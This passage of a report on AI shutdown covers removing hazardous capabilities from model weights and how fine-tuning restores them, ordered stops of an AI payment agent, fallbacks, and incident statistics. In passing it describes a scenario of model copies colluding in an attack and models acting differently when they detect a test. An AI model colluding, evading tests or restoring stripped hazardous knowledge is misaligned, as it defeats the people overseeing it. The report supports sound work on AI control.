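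A GRAM module can also be turned up or down gradually. When the researchers raised its contribution from zero to one, the capability returned to its normal level and general performance did not change. A developer could therefore switch off virology while the model was running and restore it later without retraining, which makes GRAM the closest of the methods here to an ordinary switch.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

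Reserving weights from the start doesn't help with models that already exist. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues worked on finished models with a method called REX. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. In each layer of Qwen3.5, the router picks eight experts for each token from a pool of 256.

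REX finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text activates most, relative to ordinary text. It copies them as new experts and weakens the originals. Further training on hazardous text changes only the new experts, while training on ordinary text changes only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts, and the old experts gradually lose their hazardous knowledge. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light round of RMU to remove the hazardous knowledge that remains.

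Much of the drop in Qwen3.5's hazardous biology score came from the cleanup with RMU. Deleting the experts reduced the score only to 62.9 percent, and RMU then brought it down to 32.4. Putting the experts back into the cleaned model raised it to 80.8, so the experts did hold the knowledge. The general score ended 5.2 points below the original, at 77.2, and most of that loss was in biology and health subjects.

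Because guessing scores 25 percent, the useful measure is the share of the model's score above guessing that a method has removed:

(original score − new score) ÷ (original score − 25).

For REX before fine-tuning, this is (83.2 − 32.4) ÷ (83.2 − 25), or 87 percent. The table gives the same measure after 250 million tokens of fine-tuning.

| Method, on Qwen3.5 | Removed before fine-tuning | Still removed afterward |
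|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 67% | 8% |
| REX, with the new experts in place during fine-tuning and deleted afterward | 87% | 69% |
| REX, with the new experts deleted before fine-tuning | 87% | 35% |

The paper's headline result, 69 percent, applies when the developer does all its fine-tuning before deleting the experts and publishing the model. The published model no longer has those experts to absorb new training, so the 35 percent is probably a better guide to what would happen if someone downloaded and fine-tuned it. Even that result comes from training on text without life-science material, and an attacker would presumably train on biology directly. REX is still a clear improvement on RMU, and models of this size are large enough to be useful.

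Removing a model's knowledge of one subject can also hurt its performance on unrelated ones. In Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion weights, removing hazardous cybersecurity knowledge reduced the score on school math problems from 71.4 to 53.6 percent. Later fine-tuning restored most of the lost performance.

### Building a model from separate modules

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) keeps knowledge separate by training each expert on its own. The researchers designed it for organizations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. They started with a public model of 7 billion weights. For each contributor, they froze that model, added an expert beside it and trained only the new expert and the router entry that determines when the model uses it. They combined the public model with seven of these experts, on subjects such as news, code and math, into a model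 with 37 billion weights. To withdraw an expert, the operator runs the model without that expert and its router entry.

When the researchers left out the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles, and its performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. But there was little news-writing ability to remove, since the public model alone scored 76.0 on news writing, against 80.7 for the full system. Math would be a more demanding test, since the public model scored 8.2 and the full system 48.5.

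Leaving out an expert guarantees that its contributor's data has no influence, because no other weights learned from that data. The model may still have the ability, though, because another expert may have learned it from other data, as the one trained on educational texts did with some math. A developer who wanted to remove virology this way would have to keep virology text out of the training data for the public model and every other expert, and so would again have to find all of that text.

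### What developers can use now

The approaches differ in when the developer has to act and in how well they survive the release of the weights.

| Approach | When the developer has to act | How approved users keep the capability | Protection once strangers have the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | At any time | The developer relaxes the classifier | None |
| Unlearning | After training | The developer keeps the original model | Weak, since fine-tuning restores the knowledge |
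| Removable weights | Before training, or by retraining a mixture-of-experts model | The developer leaves the weights in | Better than unlearning, but retraining can still restore the knowledge |
| Separate modules | Before training | The operator includes the module | Depends on what the other modules have learned |

Only diversion has been used in a large public service, with Fable 5 and its successor. Anyone can download FlexOlmo, but it is a research model. Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM in production, and they warn that it would add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The REX results suggest that much of the separation can survive, at least if the removable part stays in place during that training.

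A developer would have to use diversion for a problem that appears overnight, because every other approach needs new training or an existing module. Diversion can also draw finer distinctions. The experiments on weights removed whole subjects or a whole language, while Fable 5.1's safeguards let the model find a software flaw but stop it from writing the attack. A utility that relies on AI to check its control software needs that distinction, because a model with no knowledge of cybersecurity couldn't check it.

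## Stopping in an order that ends in a safe state, and restarting

After choosing what to stop, the designer has to decide how abruptly and in what order to stop it, so that the system ends in a safe state. Stopping or restarting too hastily can leave the system in an unsafe state.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways to stop. *Stop Categories*, from a manual by the robot maker Universal Robots, summarizes them. A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

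In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing off its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the motors stay powered while the arm slows down and keep it on the path. A category 2 stop allows the quickest restart, but a fault could set the arm moving again. Presumably for that reason, *Stop Category*, a reference page from the sensor maker wenglor, permits categories 0 and 1 in case of danger and reserves category 2 for changes of operating mode.

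An AI agent can stop in roughly the same three ways.

| Category | Machine | AI agent | Main risk for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | End the harness's process in the middle of a task | Staff may not know how far the task got |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Finish or cancel the current step, then end the process | The agent can do more harm in the meantime |
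| 2 | Stop under control, keep the power on | Pause the agent but keep its memory and credentials | The agent can resume before anyone has found the fault |

The comparison with robots is imperfect because a robot soon stops moving without power, whereas a payment instruction can still go through after the agent that sent it has been shut down. In a category 1 stop, the harness or a separate program should also decide which work to finish, because a faulty model cannot be relied on to choose well.

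Schneider Electric explains that the stop categories a machine must have depend on a risk assessment and on what the machine does. The water utility can stop its chlorine warning abruptly, since the warning has no unfinished work, but would normally use a controlled stop for its purchasing agent. A pause is suitable when an alarm may be false. Gulf News reports that OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless staff establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If the alert is real, staff should then withdraw the agent's credentials, because a paused agent still has them.

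### Why an abrupt stop can cause a release

A simple calculation shows why a process plant needs a sequenced stop. Suppose a reactor holds 10 tonnes of liquid in which a reaction gives off 500 kilowatts of heat, and a cooling pump removes the heat as fast as the reaction produces it. A button that cut the power to the whole unit would stop the pump. It would not stop the reaction, because the chemicals are already mixed. If warming a kilogram of the liquid by one degree takes 2 kilojoules, the temperature would start to rise by

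500 ÷ (10,000 × 2) = 0.025 °C per second,

or 1.5 °C a minute. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C, so within about five minutes this one would give off twice as much heat, with nothing to remove it. The liquid might then boil and burst the vessel, which is the release that the button was supposed to prevent. Operators should instead shut off the supply of chemicals first, keep cooling until the reaction has died down, and cut the power last.

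Engineers can make a system end in a safe state even when the power fails if they work out beforehand what state each part will end up in. Perez describes a common design in which losing power or signal drives the plant toward its safe state. A spring might close the supply valve when the current fails, while a tank above the reactor feeds cooling water by gravity. Software can work the same way. If a bank holds a payment until a person releases it, the payment stays on hold if the agent stops running.

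The shutdown system also needs protection, so an AI agent should not be able to edit the program that stops it. Perez recounts how investigators in 2017 found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers, and staff discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

### The train at Lac-Mégantic

A stopped system can look safe for some time before it fails. On the evening of July 5, 2013, a locomotive engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles from Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Hand brakes on seven vehicles and air brakes on the locomotives held it in place. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, as they normally do, and only a running locomotive could restore it. The engineer had shut down all but the first of the five locomotives.

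That locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel, which shut it down at 11:58 p.m. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* found that the firefighters had followed the railway's instructions. The fire went out, and everyone left. The air pressure in the brakes then fell by about 1 pound per square inch a minute. At 12:58 a.m., when it had dropped from 69 to 27, the train began to roll. The train reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the center of the town, where the burning oil killed 47 people.

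Several other protections could have prevented this. Nobody started another locomotive. The firefighters had switched off the electrical breakers, but the railway had not wired the first locomotive's safety control to apply the brakes when that happened. The train's automatic brakes respond to a drop in air pressure, but the leak was too slow to set them off. The seven hand brakes could not hold the train alone, and the railway's instructions required at least nine. The engineer had tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes would hold the train by themselves.

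Shutting down the burning locomotive was reasonable. The mistake was treating the parked train as safe when its safety depended on the engine that the firefighters had to stop. A designer should therefore check what depends on the part to be stopped, and test the safe state with that part actually off.

The train stood still for an hour after the shutdown, so someone checking after ten minutes would have seen nothing moving. Stopping an AI function can have a similarly delayed effect. Suppose the utility's pump scheduler keeps a valve closed during pipe repairs by renewing an eight-hour order. Staff stop the scheduler at noon, an hour after the last renewal. Everything looks normal until 7 p.m., when the order expires and the valve opens while people are working on the pipe.

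### Stopping a payment agent

Suppose the utility's purchasing agent begins paying every invoice twice at 10:00. By 10:40, when a clerk notices, it has created 30 payments for 15 invoices. Twelve are still in the harness's queue, the bank has received eight but not yet settled them, and ten have settled. Staff could stop the agent in this order:

1. **Block new tasks.** Staff redirect incoming invoices to the accounts department, so that the queue stops growing.
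2. **Withdraw permission to act.** They revoke the credential with which the agent sends payments. The twelve queued payments can no longer leave.
3. **Settle or cancel pending actions.** They go through the 30 payments and decide what to do with each one.
4. **Preserve records.** They copy the queue, the logs, the model's inputs and outputs, and the software versions to a place where the agent can't write.
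5. **End the processes.** They turn off the automatic restart and shut down the harness.
6. **Check for remaining activity.** They look for scheduled jobs, other copies of the agent and new instructions at the bank.

The third step takes the most work, because the right action depends on how far each payment has got.

| Status at 10:40 | Payments | Duplicates | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued in the harness | 12 | 6 | Delete the duplicates and pay the other six by hand |
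| Sent but not settled | 8 | 4 | Ask the bank to cancel the duplicates and let the other four go through |
| Settled | 10 | 5 | Ask suppliers to return the duplicates or credit them against the next invoice |

If the bank cancels all four duplicates in time, the utility has only five payments to recover.

Staff need their own access to the bank for this, since they have just revoked the agent's. The utility should arrange this access in advance by giving staff a credential that can cancel payments and that the agent never holds.

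Ending the processes first could have caused two problems. If the harness kept its queue only in memory, staff would lose the list of what it was about to send. The bank might also have received a payment instruction that the harness had not yet recorded as sent. The utility's records would still show that payment as queued, so a clerk might pay the invoice again by hand, repeating the fault that the stop was meant to end. The usual protection is to give every payment a unique reference number, so the bank rejects a second instruction with the same number. Staff should also compare the harness's records with the bank's before they pay anything by hand.

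Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard can make a problem look over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. The final check has to last long enough to catch this delayed work. If the agent normally sends a batch of payments at 2 a.m., a lack of activity in the afternoon is little evidence that it has stopped. The agent has reached a safe state when it has no credentials and no queued work, staff know the status of every payment, and someone else is handling the invoices.

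### When to cut first

The whole sequence might take half an hour, but the first two steps take a minute or so and prevent most of the further harm. Speed should override the order when staff can't withdraw the agent's permissions quickly, or when an attacker controls the agent and could use the time to delete records. Let h be the harm per minute while the agent keeps acting, T the extra minutes that an orderly stop takes, and D the cost of the loose ends that an abrupt stop leaves. Staff should cut at once if

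h × T > D.

If the agent is sending $4,000 in duplicate payments a minute and an orderly stop would take ten minutes longer than an immediate one, waiting costs $40,000. An immediate stop might leave a few payments with unknown status, and tracing them might cost $3,000 in staff time, so staff should stop the agent immediately. For the chemical reactor, cutting the cooling could cause an explosion, and no likely financial loss would justify that. When a server has to stop at once, disconnecting its network is often better than cutting its power, because this preserves the agent's memory for the investigation.

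The broker Knight Capital had no such rule on August 1, 2012. Its automated router sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges from eight servers. A technician had installed new code on seven of them but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once activated this function. When orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server, the old function kept sending orders to the market, because Knight had moved the counter that should have stopped it and had never retested the function.

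Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders reaching those servers then activated the old function there as well, and the losses grew faster. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, describes how 212 customer orders became 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of the fault. (It settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

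Going back to an earlier version is a common and often good response to a bad update, but it changes a running system and does not by itself stop anything. It also helps only if the earlier version is sound. Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked whichever code was at fault, and staff could then have looked for the cause without losing money every second. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and had not told its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. One of Knight's trading groups automatically shut down certain strategies when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no comparable safeguard.

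Poor labeling slowed the diagnosis. The unwanted trades collected in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the trades had come from.

### Google Cloud's restart

In Google Cloud's outage of June 12, 2025, the stop worked, but the restart caused much of the delay. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's incident report. A program called Service Control checks every request against the customer's limits. One of its new features could not handle blank fields, and at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time a policy update containing them reached every region within seconds. Service Control crashed around the world and crashed again each time it restarted.

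Google had built a "red button" that could disable only the new feature. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had used the button everywhere within 40. The smaller regions began to recover, but in some larger ones, including us-central-1, so many copies of Service Control started at once that they overloaded the database they all had to read. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, while engineers limited how many copies could start and sent some of the traffic to other databases.

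The report attributes the overload to a missing safeguard, randomized exponential backoff. A program with this safeguard waits a random time before retrying, and the range of possible waits doubles with each failure, for example from 0 to 2ⁿ seconds after the nth failure. Suppose 6,000 copies start together and the database can serve 100 a second. If they all retry after exactly one second, they overload it again. After the seventh failure, random waits spread them over 128 seconds, or about 47 a second, which the database can handle.

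The outage also disabled the page where Google reports outages, so the first notice came about an hour late. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. Staff should keep everything they need for a restart, including instructions and monitoring, on equipment that the stop doesn't affect.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Staff may have to stop a system on suspicion, but they usually have time to gather better evidence before restarting it, so restarting should be a separate decision. Perez describes the staged return of Fable 5 as conditional on evidence, and notes that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit restarting.

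Aviation has a more developed procedure. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor led the flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told crews to follow a revised emergency procedure and told Boeing to work on the software, but the 737 MAX kept flying. The FAA grounded it on March 13, 2019, after the second crash, and it stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

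The FAA (2020) first established the causes, then listed seven problems that Boeing had to address. One had played no known part in either crash: a wider analysis had found an extremely remote failure in the flight computers that would have needed a quick response from the pilots. To fix these problems, Boeing changed the software so that it compares two sensors, acts only once for each high reading and leaves the pilots enough control to recover. Boeing also added a monitor that shuts down erroneous commands, so safety no longer depends on how fast the crew reacts, as it did under the 2018 emergency procedure.

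Validation took most of the following year. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists tests of failure conditions, trials with crews from four airlines, two software audits and a week of certification flights. Experts who had not worked on the original certification reviewed the changes, and the public could comment on them. This outside review matters a good deal because the FAA had approved the original design and the timeline is its account of its own work.

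The 737 MAX did not return to service immediately after the FAA lifted its ban on November 18, 2020. According to AINonline's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020), the FAA first had to approve each US airline's revised pilot training. Airlines had to modify every existing aircraft and test its two sensors, while FAA staff individually inspected those built during the grounding. *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020), a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, says that Boeing planned to monitor all MAX flights around the clock.

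### Restarting the payment agent

A utility can't spend 20 months on a purchasing agent, but it can follow the same steps in a week or two. Suppose staff find that the harness resends any payment the bank has not confirmed within 30 seconds, and that the bank was slow that morning. The fix is to give each payment a unique reference number that the harness reuses when it resends the payment.

Staff should then look for the same weakness elsewhere, for instance in the program that orders chemicals. In October 2011, a Knight Capital trading desk used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but did not check whether others could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticized this narrow response after Knight's much larger loss ten months later.

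Staff can test the fix by replaying the morning's 15 invoices against a simulated bank that confirms payments slowly, and checking that the agent makes exactly 15 payments. Fifteen payments are too few to rule out a rarer fault. If one payment in 100 still went wrong, the chance of seeing no error in 300 payments would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So 300 payments without an error are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent, provided the test includes the conditions that caused the fault.

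The agent can then return in stages. For the first few days it prepares payments and a clerk sends them. Next it pays bills under $500 by itself, and later it gets its normal limit back. If it makes a duplicate payment at any stage, staff move it back to the previous one. Staff should release the invoices that piled up during the stop in small batches, so that a remaining fault affects ten payments rather than 400. Before the first batch, they have to remove every invoice that the accounts department has paid by hand, or the agent will pay it again.

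## Keeping the service going without the stopped part

Being able to shut down part of an AI system is no safeguard if doing so would cause too much harm. Suppose a hospital suspects that the AI it uses to sort emergency patients is giving heart attacks too low a priority. If nurses can sort the patients themselves, the hospital can switch the AI off without waiting for proof. Otherwise, managers will be tempted to wait, because switching it off will certainly delay treatment, while leaving it on may harm nobody. The hospital therefore needs a fallback, which is a way to do the work while the AI function is off.

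A fallback lowers the amount of evidence needed to justify stopping a part. Suppose a suspected fault, if real, does $50,000 of damage an hour. If stopping the part costs $20,000 an hour in lost service, stopping is worthwhile only when the fault is more than 40 percent likely to be real. If a fallback cuts that cost to $2,000 an hour, stopping is worthwhile when the likelihood is above 4 percent.

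### What a fallback has to do

The fallback has to handle the essential work, which is usually less than the normal workload. A hospital can delay appointment letters for two days, but it has to keep triaging emergency patients.

The fallback also has to start before the service runs out. A tank that holds six hours of water gives the utility six hours to get its pumps running by hand. If a pump that delivers a patient's medication stops, staff may have only minutes. The time to take over includes noticing the problem, deciding to stop the AI, calling people in and having them work out what the plant is doing. That last step can take longer than expected if the AI used to pick out the important alarms.

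The fallback must not share the fault that prompted the shutdown. A dependency map shows shared gauges, keys and servers, but it won't show a flaw that two models picked up from similar training.

The table compares the main choices. The entries are rough, and a utility would have to replace them with its own measurements.

| Fallback | Speed of takeover | Capacity | Quality | Weaknesses it may share |
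|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier or weaker model from the same developer | Seconds to minutes, if the developer keeps it ready | Near normal, if enough servers are free | Worse on hard cases | Training, developer, key and harness |
| Another provider's model | Minutes if staff have prepared and tested it, otherwise weeks | Near normal, until other customers switch too | Similar overall, with different errors | Harness, input data and sometimes the cloud company |
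| Fixed rules | Seconds | Very high for cases the rules cover, none for the rest | Crude but predictable | Gauges and input data |
| Manual operation | Minutes to hours | Low | Good on unusual cases if staff are in practice | Screens and records that the AI supplied |

In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio advises firms to "avoid unnecessary dependence on any single provider". That would have helped in June 2026, when only Anthropic's models were withdrawn. But all the customers of a stopped provider need a substitute within the same hour. If a provider with 30 percent of the market stopped and all its customers moved to one with 20 percent, the second provider's load would rise to two and a half times its usual level. It would probably turn some customers away, so a utility that relies on this fallback should reserve capacity by contract.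 Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to be more exposed because they have less money to spend on a range of models.

Operators can combine these fallbacks. Rules can take over within seconds and hold the plant steady while people prepare to handle the cases the rules don't cover.

### Sending the work to an older model

Under a proposal called safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers to have a tested way, for each important use, to take their model offline quickly without seriously disrupting the task. Hospitals already have to keep backup power for similar reasons. The argument for requiring this is that a provider profits from leaving a dangerous model on, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

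In the proposal's example, written before the release of GPT-5, a company uses GPT-5 to watch its network for attacks, and OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of the model are colluding to launch one. OpenAI notifies every customer that uses GPT-5 for cyberdefense and sends their requests to GPT-4, with the instructions reworded to suit the older model. It also makes its detection of attempts to bypass safeguards more sensitive, and the company brings in security experts to work alongside GPT-4. Depending on the threat, OpenAI may move GPT-5's other work as well. GPT-5 returns after OpenAI has stopped the threat, analyzed it and made fixes. OpenAI and the company plan and test all of these steps beforehand.

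Rerouting requests is practical, since Fable 5 already sends some to a weaker model. Moving every request is harder, because the developer has to keep the old model available with enough servers to handle the full load, even though it may never need them.

Replacing the stopped model with a related one may not help, because both may have the same flaw. A developer may train successive models on much of the same data, with similar methods. If GPT-5 learned to collude from something in that training, GPT-4 could have learned it too, though it would presumably be less capable of colluding successfully. Changing providers doesn't always help either. Other models could also reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, so moving Fable 5's users to one of them would not have removed that danger.

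A developer can check for some shared flaws by testing the old model on the requests that the new one failed. This works for ordinary errors but is much less reliable for collusion, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

The older model is also worse at the job. In the worked example, GPT-4 defends a network against copies of a stronger model, so the company needs its human experts. Weaker models are only the proposal's first suggestion for a fallback, and it leaves open which fallback would be best.

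### How many people it takes

People are less likely than a second model to share the first one's flaws, but they are slow. Suppose an AI in the water utility's control room makes 400 decisions an hour. Six staff who can each make 20 an hour would make 120, leaving 280 unmade every hour.

Now suppose fixed rules can handle 240 of the 400, such as starting a pump when a tank runs low. That leaves 160 decisions, which need eight people. If D is the number of decisions an hour, R the number that rules can handle and s the number that one person can make, the staff needed are

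(D − R) ÷ s = (400 − 240) ÷ 20 = 8.

Without the rules, the utility would need 20 people.

The utility needs eight people on duty at any one time, so a three-day interruption requires at least 16 trained people if nobody works more than twelve hours a day. Staff may also tire and slow down. If they slow to 16 decisions an hour each, the same work takes ten people on duty and 20 in all. If the first of them need half an hour to reach the control room, 80 decisions will be waiting when they arrive.

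### Choosing what to drop first

If the utility has only its six staff, they can make 120 of the 160 remaining decisions each hour, and it has to drop the other 40. It should choose which decisions to drop before an emergency, starting with the work that can wait longest.

| Work left after the rules take their share | Decisions an hour | What happens if nobody does it | How long it can wait |
|---|---|---|---|
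| Water-quality alarms | 20 | Unsafe water may reach customers | Minutes |
| Burst and leak alarms | 40 | Streets flood and pressure falls | About an hour |
| Customer enquiries | 60 | Mostly inconvenience, though some calls report discolored water | Hours |
| Maintenance orders | 40 | Equipment wears out sooner | Days |

Dropping the maintenance orders closes the gap. If only four staff turn up, the utility also has to drop 40 of the 60 enquiries, so it needs a quick way to pick out the calls about discolored water, such as a recorded menu.

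Most of the dropped work still has to be done later. After three days, 2,880 maintenance orders would be waiting, and six people doing nothing else would need 24 hours to clear them. A plan that works for three days may therefore fail in the third week.

When tasks take different amounts of time, the utility should compare the harm each one prevents per minute of work. Handling a twelve-minute billing dispute takes as long as handling four burst alarms at three minutes each. Priorities may also change as the interruption goes on, since a chemical order can wait until the chlorine is nearly gone.

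### Do people lose the skill?

These calculations assume that staff can still do the work. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, doubts that they will always be able to. "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable," he told a conference (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 70 percent of nurses and 77 percent of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. But neither the discomfort nor the worry shows that anyone has lost a skill.

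The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) covers four Polish centers that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. After its introduction, the AI was on for some dates and off for others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without it, 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each center after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

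Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterward, on days without the AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The two periods are hard to compare, mainly because they involved different patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The later patients were somewhat younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The age adjustment accounted only for whether a patient was 60 or over, so it may have missed part of this difference. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report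 how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can affect how much they find.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that neither the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is stronger for the advanced adenomas, whose number hardly changed. The overall average dropped from 0.54 to 0.43, and the study may have been too small for that drop to reach statistical significance.

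On days when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still fewer than before they had the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already deteriorated. But the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rates both with and without the AI.

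Two later studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese center for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. The analysis covered 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). The doctors' detection rates without AI held steady, and those who had started with high rates kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered only one center and that developers of the AI were on the research team. Ordinary learning over the three years could also have hidden a loss of skill.

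*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors, who worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped using it. The confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 percent, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one is possible.

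Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss may therefore be temporary. That is encouraging for a long interruption, but the first days of a shutdown are more like the Polish study, because people who used the AI yesterday are working without it today. The Norwegian result is an average over the months after the AI was removed, so it is weak evidence about those first days.

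In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish finding as a signal from a single study and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. This seems fair.

In experiments outside medicine, people also did worse after losing help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers randomly gave some of 585 participants an AI to help with fraction problems. After the researchers took it away, that group solved fewer problems than the group that had never had it. The participants were practicing fractions, so a utility can learn little from this result about operators with twenty years' experience.

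*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that participants who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the gap doesn't prove that the help caused harm. Those who asked for help also did better with the AI than without it, so a utility can't judge its fallback by how well staff perform while the AI is running.

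*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests introducing an AI tool to teams in random order and tracking how well each team works without it. A before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from changes in effort or case difficulty. A utility with twelve plants could give the tool to three more each quarter and test all twelve without it. It could also assign extra manual practice at random to find out whether practice prevents a decline in skill.

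Some lost skills may stop mattering if the new tool can deal with its own failures. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, said at the same conference as Poon that he had once feared doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, the technology could handle many of those complications itself. This does not help in a shutdown, when staff have to work without the tool.

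### A duty to keep essential services running

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a legal duty to sustain essential services during an AI interruption. The duty would cover only a defined minimum, such as triaging patients, authorizing payments or maintaining water supplies. Each sector would set its own minimum, because interruptions do more harm in some sectors than in others. The supervising authority would also need a plan for acting without the systems it might order stopped.

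Perez finds nothing in existing law that requires an organization to be able to deliver its service without AI. American rules for health records, the power grid and banks cover emergencies and recovery but don't require this. On this point, the AI Kill Switch Act would only list switching to a backup or an earlier version among the measures for the government to consider.

Perez also wants institutions to keep offline copies of essential records where an agent can't change them. Manual operation depends on this, since a nurse who takes over from an AI has to know which drugs each patient has already received.

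The obvious objection is that standby capacity is expensive. Keeping eight extra people on duty around the clock takes 8 × 168 = 1,344 hours of work a week, or 34 full-time employees before holidays and sickness. At $70,000 each, that is about $2.4 million a year for an interruption that may never happen. The utility could instead train 16 people who normally do other jobs and give each of them one eight-hour shift a month without the AI. That comes to 1,536 hours a year, less than one full-time job. (It leaves out the cost of the work these people would abandon in an emergency.)

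Standby capacity also decays, and a monthly shift may not be enough to prevent this. In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of the later colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate on those still fell. If the fall was real, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Practice with feedback might do better, such as a supervisor showing operators which alarms they missed, but none of these studies tested that. Rules also go out of date, because those written for today's plant won't cover a pump installed next year.

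Competition tempts companies to drop their alternatives, so the cost of keeping them is partly an argument for requiring them by law. If two rival banks must keep the same minimum, neither can gain an advantage by cutting it.

A duty to keep the service going would also limit how much work an operator could hand to AI. If the utility's AI grew from 400 decisions an hour to 4,000 and rules still covered 60 percent, the remaining 1,600 would need 80 people on shift. The utility would have to write better rules, show that much of the new work could wait, or leave some of it with people from the start.

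## Deciding who may order a stop and on what evidence

A fallback makes a stop affordable, but somebody still has to order it. In most recorded cases of harm from AI, nobody did.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The best figures come from Perez's incident study, which uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the categories, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each sort the other 1,400 independently. The first step was to check whether AI was central to the harm. It was only incidental in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

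For each of these incidents, the models recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop had been feasible. Withdrawing a system after the harm was over didn't count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child in a Silicon Valley shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but this didn't count because nobody had interrupted the harm.

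By this definition, nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80 percent. Of the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems in 76, government agencies ordered the stop in 58, courts ordered it in 41, and platforms or cloud companies cut off the system in 34. Only 32 stops came from a technical cutoff inside the system.

In 340 of the 972 incidents in which no stop was made, somebody could have used an available stop but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but something it needed was missing.

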